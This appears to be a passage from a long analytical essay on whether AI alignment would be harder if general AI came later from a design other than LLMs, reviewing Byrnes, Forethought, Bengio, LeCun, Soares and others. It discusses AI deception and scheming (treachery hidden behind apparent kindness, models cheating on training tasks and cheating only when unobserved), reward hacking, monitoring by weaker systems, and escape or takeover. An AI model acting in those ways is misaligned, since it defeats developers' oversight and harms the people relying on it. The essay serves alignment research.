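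Even as a planning rule, worst-case thinking doesn't suit everyone. Shlegeris notes that preparation does the most good where success and failure are about equally likely, which gives people a reason to focus on surprisingly bad cases only if they put the risk of failure below 50%. The pessimistic assumptions must also leave a problem that someone could solve. Researchers can work on the problem of a new design that makes their interpretability tools useless, but they have nothing to work on if they assume only that the design could be anything.

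## The view that today's methods are unusually easy to align

Some people expect later AI to be harder to align because they think LLMs are unusually easy to align, not because later designs are unknown. LLMs learn first from text that people wrote, which may make them easier to align than most other systems that could do the same work. If so, almost any change of design would make alignment harder. This argument doesn't assume that surprises tend to make alignment harder, but it fails if LLMs turn out to be about as hard to align as other designs.

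### Forethought's comparison with StarCraft

Forethought argues that LLMs gain a deep understanding of human values from human text, so later training can fairly easily get them to act on those values. It would probably be much harder to give human goals to a system that had learned only to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Forethought isn't sure that LLMs are unusually safe, but it considers this possibility the most convincing reason to think that the risk of AI takeover would be lower if advanced AI arrived early.

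Forethought still thinks better preparation probably makes later dates safer overall. It uses the effective altruism community, which has grown by 10 to 25% a year, as a guide to how fast resources might grow. At those rates the community would be two to six times as large after eight years, although Forethought admits that the movement could fizzle out or lose its values.

Forethought also expects that if general AI arrives late, it will improve more slowly afterward, since whatever delayed it would probably make later improvements harder too. Slower progress would help because the most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker AI systems that developers trust to monitor stronger ones and help align them. These methods work less well if the stronger systems improve too quickly. But a new design might not provide any weaker systems that developers can trust.

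### How predicting text becomes behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who criticised the rocket analogy, gives a more detailed account of why learning from text matters. He starts by asking where an AI system's skill comes from, since random outputs would almost never add up to a competent plan. For an LLM, he says, 99% of the answer is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances.

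Pretraining, the first stage of an LLM's training, teaches it to predict text. If the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, so the model learns to produce the text it learns to expect. By contrast, a person who hears a sentence may learn to expect certain sounds, but to say the sentence they have to move their own mouth and want to say it. Byrnes notes that people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

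On Byrnes's account, LLMs have been easy to align because pretraining gives them much more genuine kindness than treacherous kindness. When people are kind in the texts an LLM learns from, they usually aren't planning a betrayal, so a model that copies them mostly copies genuine kindness. It also picks up a lot of grumpy and incoherent behaviour, which developers then try to train away. To use invented numbers, suppose that 60% of a pretrained model's behaviour is reliably nice, 1% is nice only until there is a chance to betray someone, and 39% is openly bad. Training on human ratings could remove the bad 39%. But raters can't tell the other two kinds apart, so the ratio between them would stay at 60 to 1, and the treacherous kind would make up only about 1.6% of the total.

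The account assumes that later training adds little to what pretraining taught. Byrnes illustrates this with made-up chances of an LLM proving a difficult theorem: one in 10⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after RL on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and later training by 300, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

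Yudkowsky has objected that LLMs are predictors, not imitators. He often compares them to an actress behind a mask, who can predict a kind character's lines without being kind. Byrnes thinks this comparison relies too much on how people predict, since people can expect one thing and separately decide what to do about it. But he accepts that LLMs don't always generalise as a person would, and he mentions the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. If Yudkowsky is right, human text gives much less reason to think LLMs are easier to align than other designs.

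### Why brain-like AGI would be harder

Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come from what he calls "brain-like AGI" rather than from LLMs. This design, which nobody has invented yet, would use the same learning methods as the human brain. He thinks that, for alignment purposes, it would have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 game-playing RL system, than with an LLM.

A system of this kind learns how the world works, predicts the results of various plans, and chooses the plan it rates highest. Those ratings ultimately come from past rewards. Watching people improves the system's predictions but gives it no new aims. In Byrnes's example, someone with no social instincts who sees Ahmed queue and get ice cream learns that queueing is a way to get it, but will join the queue only if they already want some. In the same way, a brain-like system could learn how people respond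 to kindness, lies and threats, and then use whichever served its aims. Byrnes expects that, without new alignment methods, such a system would treat people as a resource to exploit, and that any kindness would be an act it kept up until it had an opportunity to betray them.

Developers would have to give brain-like AGI good aims through its reward function, the code that determines what earns a reward. RL systems have often exploited loopholes in such code. One paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Many LLM researchers now dismiss this worry because LLMs usually understand what a request means. Byrnes thinks LLMs have this understanding because of pretraining, which brain-like AGI would lack.

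Developers of brain-like AGI could train a second network to recognise good behaviour and use its judgements as the reward, much as they do for LLMs. Byrnes doubts this would be enough. In an LLM, this kind of reward puts "a gentle thumb on the scale", and developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state. In brain-like AGI, the reward would have to build all of the system's behaviour from scratch. The system could also earn the reward either by avoiding bad behaviour or by not getting caught, and Byrnes expects it to learn the second.

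Brain-like AGI would also keep learning as it worked, so its aims could change after developers had checked them. The continued learning would also make it hard for weaker AI systems to supervise it. If a system had spent six months planning a new company, a supervisor couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning much of what it had learned. Byrnes doesn't know how to make even weak brain-like systems trustworthy, and he doubts that LLMs are capable enough to make much difference. If he is right, one of Forethought's reasons for thinking later dates are safer is weaker for brain-like AGI than for LLMs.

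Byrnes says the human brain also runs on RL and planning, yet most people aren't ruthless. He thinks this is because evolution built social instincts into the brain's reward function. He guesses that programmers could write the part responsible for compassion and following norms in dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. So he claims that aligning brain-like AGI would take a discovery that aligning LLMs hasn't required so far, not that it would be impossible.

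### Whether more capable LLMs would stay easy to align

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) extends the argument to every route to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Byrnes says the only known methods that could explain how an AI system accomplishes impressive things are imitation and "consequentialism", which means choosing actions for their results. Consequentialism can turn a harmless-sounding aim into a ruthless one. A system that aims to make someone happy might drug them, and one taught that lying is bad might learn only that getting caught is bad.

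Byrnes sees two possibilities for LLMs. If they continue to rely on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and a different design will reach superintelligence. If somebody modifies them to rely on consequentialism, they could reach superintelligence, but they would lose what made them easy to align. He expects the first, but says the difference hardly matters because both lead to ruthless systems.

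It does matter for whether a late arrival makes alignment harder than an early one. In the earlier invented example, a late arrival raised expected difficulty by 10 because half of the probability moved from successors of today's LLMs, at 40, to an unknown design, at 60. If LLMs needed so much RL to become general AI that their successors had a difficulty of 55, a late arrival would raise expected difficulty by only 2.5. Byrnes's argument makes future systems look harder to align than today's, but shrinks the difference between an early arrival and a late one. The difference would stay larger if LLMs still relied mostly on imitation when they became general AI and lost their advantage only on the way to superintelligence.

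To explain why he thinks imitation has a limit, Byrnes imagines millions of LLMs in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new data from outside. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry. He thinks LLMs from early 2026 could not make comparable progress. A single discovery by an LLM wouldn't settle this, because his test is whether LLMs could keep building new fields on top of earlier ones.

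He argues that the models would have to store their discoveries in their weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned, and that something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, he thinks their mistakes would accumulate until the models got worse. If they kept whatever helped them achieve some objective, the influence of human text would fade as they learned more.

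Some readers asked how Byrnes knew there were only two methods. One suggested that an LLM could think for a long time and then train on its best work, or that developers could build many LLMs into a larger program. Byrnes didn't think either would pass his test, though he conceded that success with the first might be good news for alignment. He thought that if there were another plausible route to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This argument is reasonable for the next few years but weaker for a design from 2045, which could rely on a method nobody has thought of yet.

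### Mixing imitation into a new design

Byrnes's contrast is strongest if the new design starts without an LLM. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Ryan Greenblatt said that if an approach like MuZero's returned, developers would probably use LLMs as a component of it. He thought the transition from one design to the other could be continuous, although the two might still differ a lot in ways that affect alignment. A new system that got much of its behaviour from LLMs could keep some of their advantage in alignment.

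Greenblatt also expected several alignment methods to work on both kinds of system, including RL from human feedback, interpretability, and control (limiting the damage an untrusted system can do). If so, work on these methods would help prepare for either kind, but that doesn't show how hard either would be to align.

Another commenter agreed with Byrnes that more RL would erode the safety of LLMs, but still preferred to start from an LLM and add the dangerous abilities gradually. At each stage, developers could study a system that had most of these abilities but not all. The commenter was nervous about the last step, when earlier alignment methods would be especially likely to fail. This resembles the problem of relying on pilot plants, except that developers would change one system step by step instead of building a much larger copy.

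An LLM could also act as a judge, rewarding a new system for following the spirit of its instructions. This would help with loopholes like the one in Tetris, because the judge could tell that a paused game isn't what the developers wanted. Byrnes objects that punishment comes too late when a failure needs to happen only once. An LLM judge would punish a system for escaping its developers' control, but only after it had escaped.

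One commenter on the 2026 essay thought that character training could keep working as an AI system learned new things. Developers already train LLMs to have a good character, and they could continue doing so during that learning. People often interpret new experiences through their existing values, which can strengthen those values, and the commenter thought an AI system might do the same. The commenter gave this a more than 50% chance of keeping human-level systems nice, but was more nervous about superintelligence.

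The disagreement is partly about whether the influence of human values must fade to zero. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that each round of new learning replaces 5% of a system's behaviour. If the new behaviour comes only from pursuing an objective, less than 1% of the original behaviour remains after 100 rounds. If character training shapes a fifth of the new behaviour each time, the share that reflects human values falls towards 20% and stays there. Nobody knows whether 20% would be enough. The share could also keep falling if the objective rewards the system for finding ways around its character.

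Another reader suggested rewarding AI systems partly on whether equally capable systems judged them to be honest. People may have evolved real kindness because their companions were good at spotting fake kindness. Byrnes replied that a capable schemer could do whatever an honest system would do whenever anyone might be watching, so the honest system would at best earn the same rewards. The reader expected the judges to improve along with the systems they judged, and thought developers could also inspect an AI system's internal workings, which people could not do with their companions.

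### How easy LLMs are to align

All of this assumes that LLMs are easy to align. In 2025, Byrnes thought LLMs generally seemed nice and found it implausible that this was a front for serious deception, but he thought the reasons for optimism about them were getting weaker. Heavy users reported that recent "reasoning" models lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. Developers had trained these models with more RL on tasks with checkable answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that faults in some of the tasks had let models succeed by cheating.

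A commenter found the same episode encouraging, writing that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 visibly cheated, the company worked on the problem, and Claude 4 cheated significantly less. This suggests that developers can correct faults in LLMs once they notice them. It is weaker evidence that the models are aligned, because a model that had learned to cheat only when nobody would notice would also appear to have improved. Byrnes wrote that LLMs already seemed to know enough about their situation to do this in principle.

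Byrnes suggests that RL on checkable tasks may have an "exchange rate", in which making a model more competent also increases its hidden treachery relative to its real niceness. Better tasks and closer supervision would reduce this increase, but he doesn't know whether it can fall to zero. In the invented example, the ratio of nice to treacherous behaviour after pretraining was 60 to 1. If RL changed it to 60 to 10, about 14% of the behaviour that looked nice would be treacherous, and raters might not notice the difference.

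By early 2026, RL made up a growing share of LLM training. One reader of the 2026 essay thought this should make Byrnes less certain that LLMs still got most of their abilities from pretraining. Byrnes had cited 2025 papers that played down the role of RL, and the reader doubted that they would stay relevant for long. In another exchange, Byrnes argued that a company could use much more computing power for RL than for pretraining without wiping out what the model had learned from human text.

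He also listed results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a system from a random start using only RL and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if RL had changed a model so much that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, but the model still wasn't ruthless. He would perhaps be confused if RL regularly produced results that the pretrained model had essentially no chance of reaching.

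Such results would also weaken the case that later designs are harder to align. If a system trained by RL alone turned out to be kind, human text would matter less than Byrnes thinks, and designs trained without it would be at less of a disadvantage. If more RL made LLMs ruthless, he would be right about why they had been easy to align, but they might lose that advantage before becoming general AI. General AI arriving late is much worse than it arriving early only if human text makes LLMs easier to align and continues to do so until they become general AI.

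### Regression to the average

If LLMs are easier to align than most designs, the next design will probably be harder, even if nobody knows of a specific problem with it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Very tall parents tend to have children who are taller than average but shorter than they are, because the children inherit only some of what made their parents tall.

Suppose the possible designs for general AI have some average difficulty, and write z for how far today's design lies from that average, in standard deviations. Write ρ for the correlation between the difficulty of today's design and that of the next one. If both come from the same normal distribution and are related in the usual linear way, then

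expected difficulty of the next design = ρ × z

remaining standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²)

The table illustrates a case where today's design is 1.5 standard deviations easier than average. The last two columns give the results in units of work, assuming that designs have an average difficulty of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, which puts today's design at 40.

| Correlation | Expected position | Remaining spread | Chance of being harder than today's | Expected work | Spread in work |
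|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 69% | 43 | 6 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.98 | 89% | 52 | 9.8 |

The average difficulty and the range of possible difficulties rise together because both depend on how closely the next design resembles today's. A similar design probably keeps most of what makes today's methods unusually easy to align, and its difficulty is easier to predict. A very different design is likely to lose most of that advantage, and experience with LLMs is little help in predicting how hard it will be to align.

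Suppose preparation is 60 units and alignment fails whenever difficulty exceeds preparation. The risk of failure is then 0.2% for the close relative and 21% for the distant one. Raising only the average difficulty would make the risk 9%, and widening only the spread would make it 4%. If preparation is only 45 units, the risk is 37% for the close relative and 76% for the distant one, but raising only the average would make it 88%. So the wider spread again adds to the risk when people are well prepared and reduces it when they aren't.

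The result depends heavily on how hard LLMs are to align relative to other designs. The easiest of ten designs drawn at random from a normal distribution would be about 1.5 standard deviations below average difficulty, but the easiest of three would be only about 0.85 below. Forethought compares LLMs with a single alternative, so its comparison can't show that LLMs are as unusually easy to align as the illustration assumes. If LLMs were only 0.5 below average, a change to a distant design would raise expected difficulty by 0.4 standard deviations instead of 1.2. If they were harder than average, the same formula would give a lower expected difficulty for the next design.

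Uncertainty about how hard LLMs are to align also reduces the expected rise in difficulty. If someone gives a 70% chance that LLMs are 1.5 below average in difficulty and a 30% chance that they are 0.5 above it, their expected difficulty is −0.9 relative to the average. A correlation of 0.2 then puts the next design at −0.18, a rise of 0.72.

Greenblatt suggests that a new system could include LLMs, which is a reason to expect a high correlation. Byrnes's forecast fits the formula less well. He has specific reasons to think that brain-like AGI would be hard to align, so he might expect its difficulty to be well above average rather than to fall back towards the average.

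The same illustration provides a check on Forethought's judgement that extra preparation outweighs the loss of an unusually safe design. A distant design would have the same 0.2% risk as a close relative if preparation rose from 60 to about 80. This would take between one and three years if preparation grew at the 10 to 25% a year that Forethought reports for its own community. But if half the existing preparation were useless for the new design, useful preparation would have to grow from 30 to 80, which would take about four years at the faster rate and ten at the slower one. A delay from 2027 to 2035 would then be long enough only if preparation grew by about 13% a year or more.

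## The view that later designs could be easier to align

A later design could also be easier to align than an LLM. Some researchers are working on designs that they expect to be safer, and a delay would give them more time to finish. Others think that today's training methods are a particularly bad basis for alignment, so replacing them would probably help. These arguments are independent. For example, LLMs could be harder to align than most systems even if all the current proposals fail.

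### Objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks LLMs will never lead to human-level intelligence. He proposes "objective-driven AI", which decides what to do by planning. A world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, a cost module scores each outcome, and the system picks the actions with the lowest expected cost. Developers write one part of the cost module, the "intrinsic cost", and nothing the system learns can change it. They can add a constraint by giving a high cost to, for example, handling dangerous tools. Another part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost a plan will eventually lead to.

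LeCun claims that such a system would be controllable, and that it could have something like empathy if human joy lowered the value of its cost function. This design could make alignment easier because developers would state the system's objectives explicitly instead of relying on it to learn them from text.

Steven Byrnes replied in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's paper doesn't specify the exact code for the intrinsic cost, and Byrnes argues that its suggestions, which include hunger, pain and curiosity, would backfire. A system that avoids "hunger", meaning a low battery, has a reason to secure a power supply that people can't cut off. Leaving out these drives wouldn't be enough, because the system may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a system that only wants to design a better solar cell has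 reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

LeCun's paper covers kindness in a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in the details. People could label video frames according to whether the humans in them are happy or praising the system. Developers would train a neural network to reproduce those labels, freeze it, and make it part of the intrinsic cost. But the system could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, if the delirious patients kept thanking it.

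The frozen network would have to judge scenes unlike any that people had labelled, and the critic would have to judge plans unlike any the system had tried. Planning makes their mistakes more dangerous, because the system searches for plans with a low estimated cost and will find those whose estimates are wrongly low. Suppose the cost module badly underestimates the cost of one plan in a million. A system that considers ten plans has a 0.001% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers ten million is almost certain to find one.

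Byrnes thinks the problem probably has a solution, as he does for brain-like AGI. He also believes that every way of building general AI has its own alignment problem, and that this design helps by keeping the world model and the critic separate. Developers know where each is stored and what it does, which allows interventions that wouldn't make sense for an LLM. A commenter doubted that the separation would hold, because the critic could learn to do some modelling and planning. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, another reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet his objections.

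His criticism doesn't settle whether objective-driven AI would be harder to align than an LLM, although his later argument about brain-like AGI implies that it would be. It does show that designers who can write down an objective may still not know which one to write.

LeCun's company, AMI, says its systems will be "controllable and safe". When it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Financial Express, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, quoted its chief executive as saying that the project "starts with fundamental research". According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported his training method but showed that current models are still brittle.

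Better world models wouldn't settle the question of alignment either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone can't show that a system with a world model is safe. Errors in the system's memory, evaluation of outcomes or execution of a plan can also lead to unsafe decisions.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, proposes leaving goals out of the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without trying to influence them. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of different answers to a question.

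An LLM learns to write what people write, whereas a Scientist AI would treat human statements as events that need explaining. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company says its product is safe. The system records that the company made this claim and separately estimates whether it is true. It could therefore learn from human text without adopting people's aims and biases.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

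A prediction can still affect the world. If a forecast that a candidate will win makes people more likely to vote for that candidate, a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the idea, has since added a condition called consequence invariance, under which training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. In July 2026 it released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). According to LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper argues mathematically that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the system would have to give coordinated dishonest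 answers to many separate questions, and training gives it no incentive to do so.

The argument is only as strong as the case that training won't create a hidden goal that causes coordinated errors. Suppose serious harm requires ten false answers that support one another, and each has a 10% chance of being false in the required way. If the errors are independent, the chance of all ten is one in ten billion. If a single hidden goal causes them all, the chance could be as high as 10%. The paper also makes assumptions about engineering. It discusses what a concrete design would need and does not test a finished system.

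Most developers also want AI that acts. In LawZero's plan, separate code takes a goal and proposes actions, the predictor estimates how much harm each could do, and a guardrail blocks those that are too risky. This brings back part of the original problem, because someone has to define harm and decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could turn a Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it the results of each step.

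The same guardrail could check the actions of AI agents that other developers build, which might reduce the risk from an unfamiliar design without making that design easier to align. But TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio told the Guardian the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That would require training it at the scale of the leading systems.

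### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is more a way of checking designs than a design itself. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term for systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
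- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system at the centre could have any design, including a neural network that nobody can interpret, which makes the approach especially relevant to later AI. If it worked for every design, it would limit how hard any of them could be to align, like the slow but reliable method in Cotton-Barratt's example. Researchers could also start on the world model and the specification before they knew the design.

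The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves a system safe for n steps, the chance that it is actually safe is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an illustrative error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about 0.001% per step.

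The specification may be a bigger obstacle. Engineers already write specifications for narrow tasks, such as preventing a robot from colliding with anything, but Dalrymple and colleagues say this gets harder as a system's work becomes more open-ended. Their example is a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the system believes. General AI would do nearly all kinds of intellectual work, so its developers would face this problem in most of what it does.

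People are also difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to general AI. They suggest that the world model could instead include a range of things people might do, and the verifier could check that the AI system is safe in all of those cases. But the wider the range, the fewer useful actions the verifier could approve.

They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that dangerous AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a fair reply about accuracy, but it doesn't show that people could understand such a model. A model that only the AI system can use would help it plan without helping anyone check the plan.

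*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn world models people can analyse formally. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned models with measurable error and improved an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee. The paper presents the combination as a vision for the next generation of agents, so the approach still seems far from covering general AI.

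### Which design comes first

Even if one of these proposals made alignment easy, another developer might reach general AI first with a different design. A safer design lowers expected difficulty only to the extent that developers are likely to use it.

In the earlier invented example, a late arrival had a 60% chance of coming from an unknown design with a difficulty of 60, and the expected difficulty was 52. Suppose one in ten of the unknown designs is a safer kind with a difficulty of 20, and the others stay at 60. The expected difficulty then falls only to 49.6. Half of the unknown designs would have to be of the safer kind for it to fall to 40, the figure for LLMs.

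The share may be smaller for two reasons. Developers select designs partly for their usefulness, and Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and countries favours systems that act with more autonomy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also notes that most safety-by-design approaches either don't use neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training leading systems. Those that work would have to catch up with methods that companies have spent years improving.

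Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported in January that Bengio had become much more confident in his approach, but recognised that most leading laboratories were still pursuing autonomous agents for short-term profit. LawZero started with $30 million, while AMI raised about 34 times as much for a design whose safety is much more disputed. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale.

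Safer designs might have a better chance of coming first if general AI arrives late, because there would be more time for research and for international agreement. Bengio and colleagues planned their research in stages, with quick improvements in case general AI comes soon and more ambitious ones in case it doesn't. They also hope that a safe way to get the benefits of AI would make it easier for countries to agree on rules against dangerous systems. But a delay would also give more time to people working on other designs, many of whom have more money.

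### Systems that nobody understands

The case against today's methods doesn't depend on any particular alternative. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that the field has largely given up on understanding minds. Early AI researchers tried and failed to develop a theory of how thinking works. Their successors train enormous neural networks on enormous amounts of data and mostly don't know how the results work. Bengio told TIME, in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, that training is "more like growing a plant or animal", a comparison MIRI researchers often make.

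Soares expects a system grown in this way to end up with aims related to its training in strange and specific ways. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people ended up liking ice cream frozen but not melted. He thinks nobody can reliably aim an AI system without understanding what goes on inside it. Like Yudkowsky in his comparison with an actress, he thinks an LLM's good answers to moral questions reveal little about what it actually pursues.

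Better understanding has made other technologies safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. If LLMs are harder to align than the average design because people understand them poorly, the regression calculation predicts that a change of design would make alignment easier.

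However, the other designs that could become general AI may be no easier to understand. AI researchers call it the "bitter lesson" that general methods using a lot of computing power tend to beat methods based on human insight. Soares infers that the fastest path to more powerful AI will probably continue to reveal little about how the systems work. He thinks most complicated systems work for reasons that would horrify people who looked closely, and that people should be horrified in advance by systems they haven't examined. In a footnote he adds that they should be slightly less horrified by an unexamined system, because it might turn out to be simple and well designed. By that standard, uncertainty about a later design should reduce its expected alignment difficulty only slightly.

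Soares and Forethought could both be right about LLMs. A design that people understood thoroughly might be easier to align than an LLM, while another opaque system trained without human text might be harder. Whether a change of design would make alignment easier on average then depends on which kind is more likely to replace LLMs.

Better understanding could also bring general AI sooner. Soares expects that researchers who looked inside an AI system would find a mess of coincidences and workarounds. Untangling it enough to aim the system would also show them where the system is inefficient and makes mistakes, and correcting those faults would make it more capable. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment. Understanding would therefore lower the difficulty but could also reduce the time for preparation. Suppose, with invented numbers,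 that it cuts a design's difficulty from 60 to 45 but brings general AI forward, so that preparation reaches only 40 instead of 50. Alignment would still fail, because preparation would be 5 short of the reduced difficulty.

Researchers may learn enough to predict whether a system will behave well in new situations before they learn enough to rebuild it to run more efficiently, since prediction may take less detailed knowledge. A commenter on Soares's post also disputed that people have to learn to steer a technology before they make it powerful. The Wright brothers worked on better gliders first and, according to a historian the commenter cited, quickly solved control once their glider was good enough. A similar approach might work for AI if early failures are as survivable as theirs were.

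### Why MIRI's pessimism would survive a change of design

Soares's objection to opaque systems is only part of his case. Even with a better-understood design, capability could improve faster than alignment, and governments would have to work out which developers had a real solution. Soares thinks governments might manage this if several research teams had detailed theories that predicted a system's faults in advance, but not while companies' evidence of alignment is how rarely their AI says something offensive.

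Even a good theory might fail the first time people depend on it. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but it would give the wrong answer for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. Similarly, developers can test an AI system only in situations where it can't take over, so they have to rely on theory to predict how it will behave when it can. Soares compares this to making someone the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. None of this depends on whether the system is an LLM. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares also expects that success will require clearing technical, political and moral hurdles, only some of which concern the design.

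If the risk function is S-shaped, someone this pessimistic could expect a design that is much easier to align and remain almost as worried. Suppose difficulty exceeds preparation by 8 units on the scale used earlier, and a new design lowers this to 5. The odds of failure fall to about a twentieth of what they were, but the risk falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%. Soares would rather people stopped building ever more capable AI than waited for a better design. He would have them look for another route, such as uploading, which means running human minds on computers. His fallback is to "make AI a science again", and he thinks even that would work only if people could keep the new science from leading to catastrophe first.

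## How much weight unknown designs deserve

The difference in alignment difficulty between LLMs and unfamiliar designs matters only to the extent that an unfamiliar design is likely to produce general AI. How unfamiliar the design is also matters, because much of what researchers have learned about LLMs would apply to a similar design, but very little would apply to a system that worked on different principles.

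### What a new design would share with LLMs

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander answers people who say that LLMs can never become general AI and that general AI is therefore too far away to worry about. He lists the discoveries that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. He treats the list as an evolutionary tree in which all of today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor, and he asks which ancestor they would share with a general AI that wasn't an LLM.

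Alexander thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one. He also expects it to use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on computer hardware. Well-known critics of LLMs mostly object to more specific design choices. Yann LeCun thinks the first general AI may use deep learning without being an LLM, and Gary Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

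The brain shows that a neural network can have general intelligence, though it doesn't rule out other designs. It is still a good reason to treat an unknown design as probably related to LLMs, rather than as a random pick from all possible minds.

A shared ancestor is less informative about alignment. MuZero, the game-playing system that Steven Byrnes compares to brain-like AGI, also uses deep learning, so it shares most of the LLM's ancestry. But it learned nothing from human text, which Byrnes thinks made LLMs easy to align. If he is right, a new design could share nearly everything with LLMs except what made them easy to align. Unlike species, though, designs can borrow from each other. A system from a distant branch could still include an LLM, as Ryan Greenblatt suggested, or learn from human feedback.

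Alexander also thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing other designs while LLMs keep improving with scale. If that progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals they already have. The first replacement would then be something people had already described, such as LeCun's objective-driven AI, so known alternatives would deserve more weight than unknown designs. This reasoning is weaker for 2045. If general AI still hadn't arrived by then, the companies would presumably have tried the proposals of the 2020s and found that they weren't enough.

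### Testing Lindy's law

To estimate when the next big breakthrough will come, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The LLM is nine years old by his count, so his median estimate is nine more years for a breakthrough as important, and sixteen for one as important as deep learning. He gives a 25% chance that the waits will be as short as three and five years, which he says is about when people who think LLMs are enough expect general AI.

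He explains the rule in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with two geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a passer-by who knows nothing else would be surprised to see it erupt within the hour. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems quite likely. The version of the rule behind his figures comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If A years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of another within t years is

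t / (A + t)

With A at 9, this gives 25% for three years and 50% for nine.

Other versions of the law give different answers. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses the mean, with a technology's expected remaining life proportional to its current age. If the mean wait equals the age A, the chance of a breakthrough within t years is 1 − (A / (A + t))², and the median wait for another breakthrough like the LLM drops from nine years to less than four. In Gott's version, the median wait equals the age but the mean is infinite.

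Alexander also says that the number of researchers usually grows enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant, even as discoveries get harder. That suggests a steady rate, in which case the time since the last breakthrough doesn't matter. The table compares the three assumptions, counting from 2026, with the steady rate set at one breakthrough every nine years on average.

| LLM-sized breakthrough by | Median wait equals age | Mean wait equals age | Steady rate |
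|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 44% | 28% |
| 2035 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 2045 | 68% | 90% | 88% |

Alexander's 25% is therefore at the low end, and he thinks progress will be faster than the law predicts. All three assumptions give a substantial chance of a breakthrough within three years and a much higher chance by 2045.

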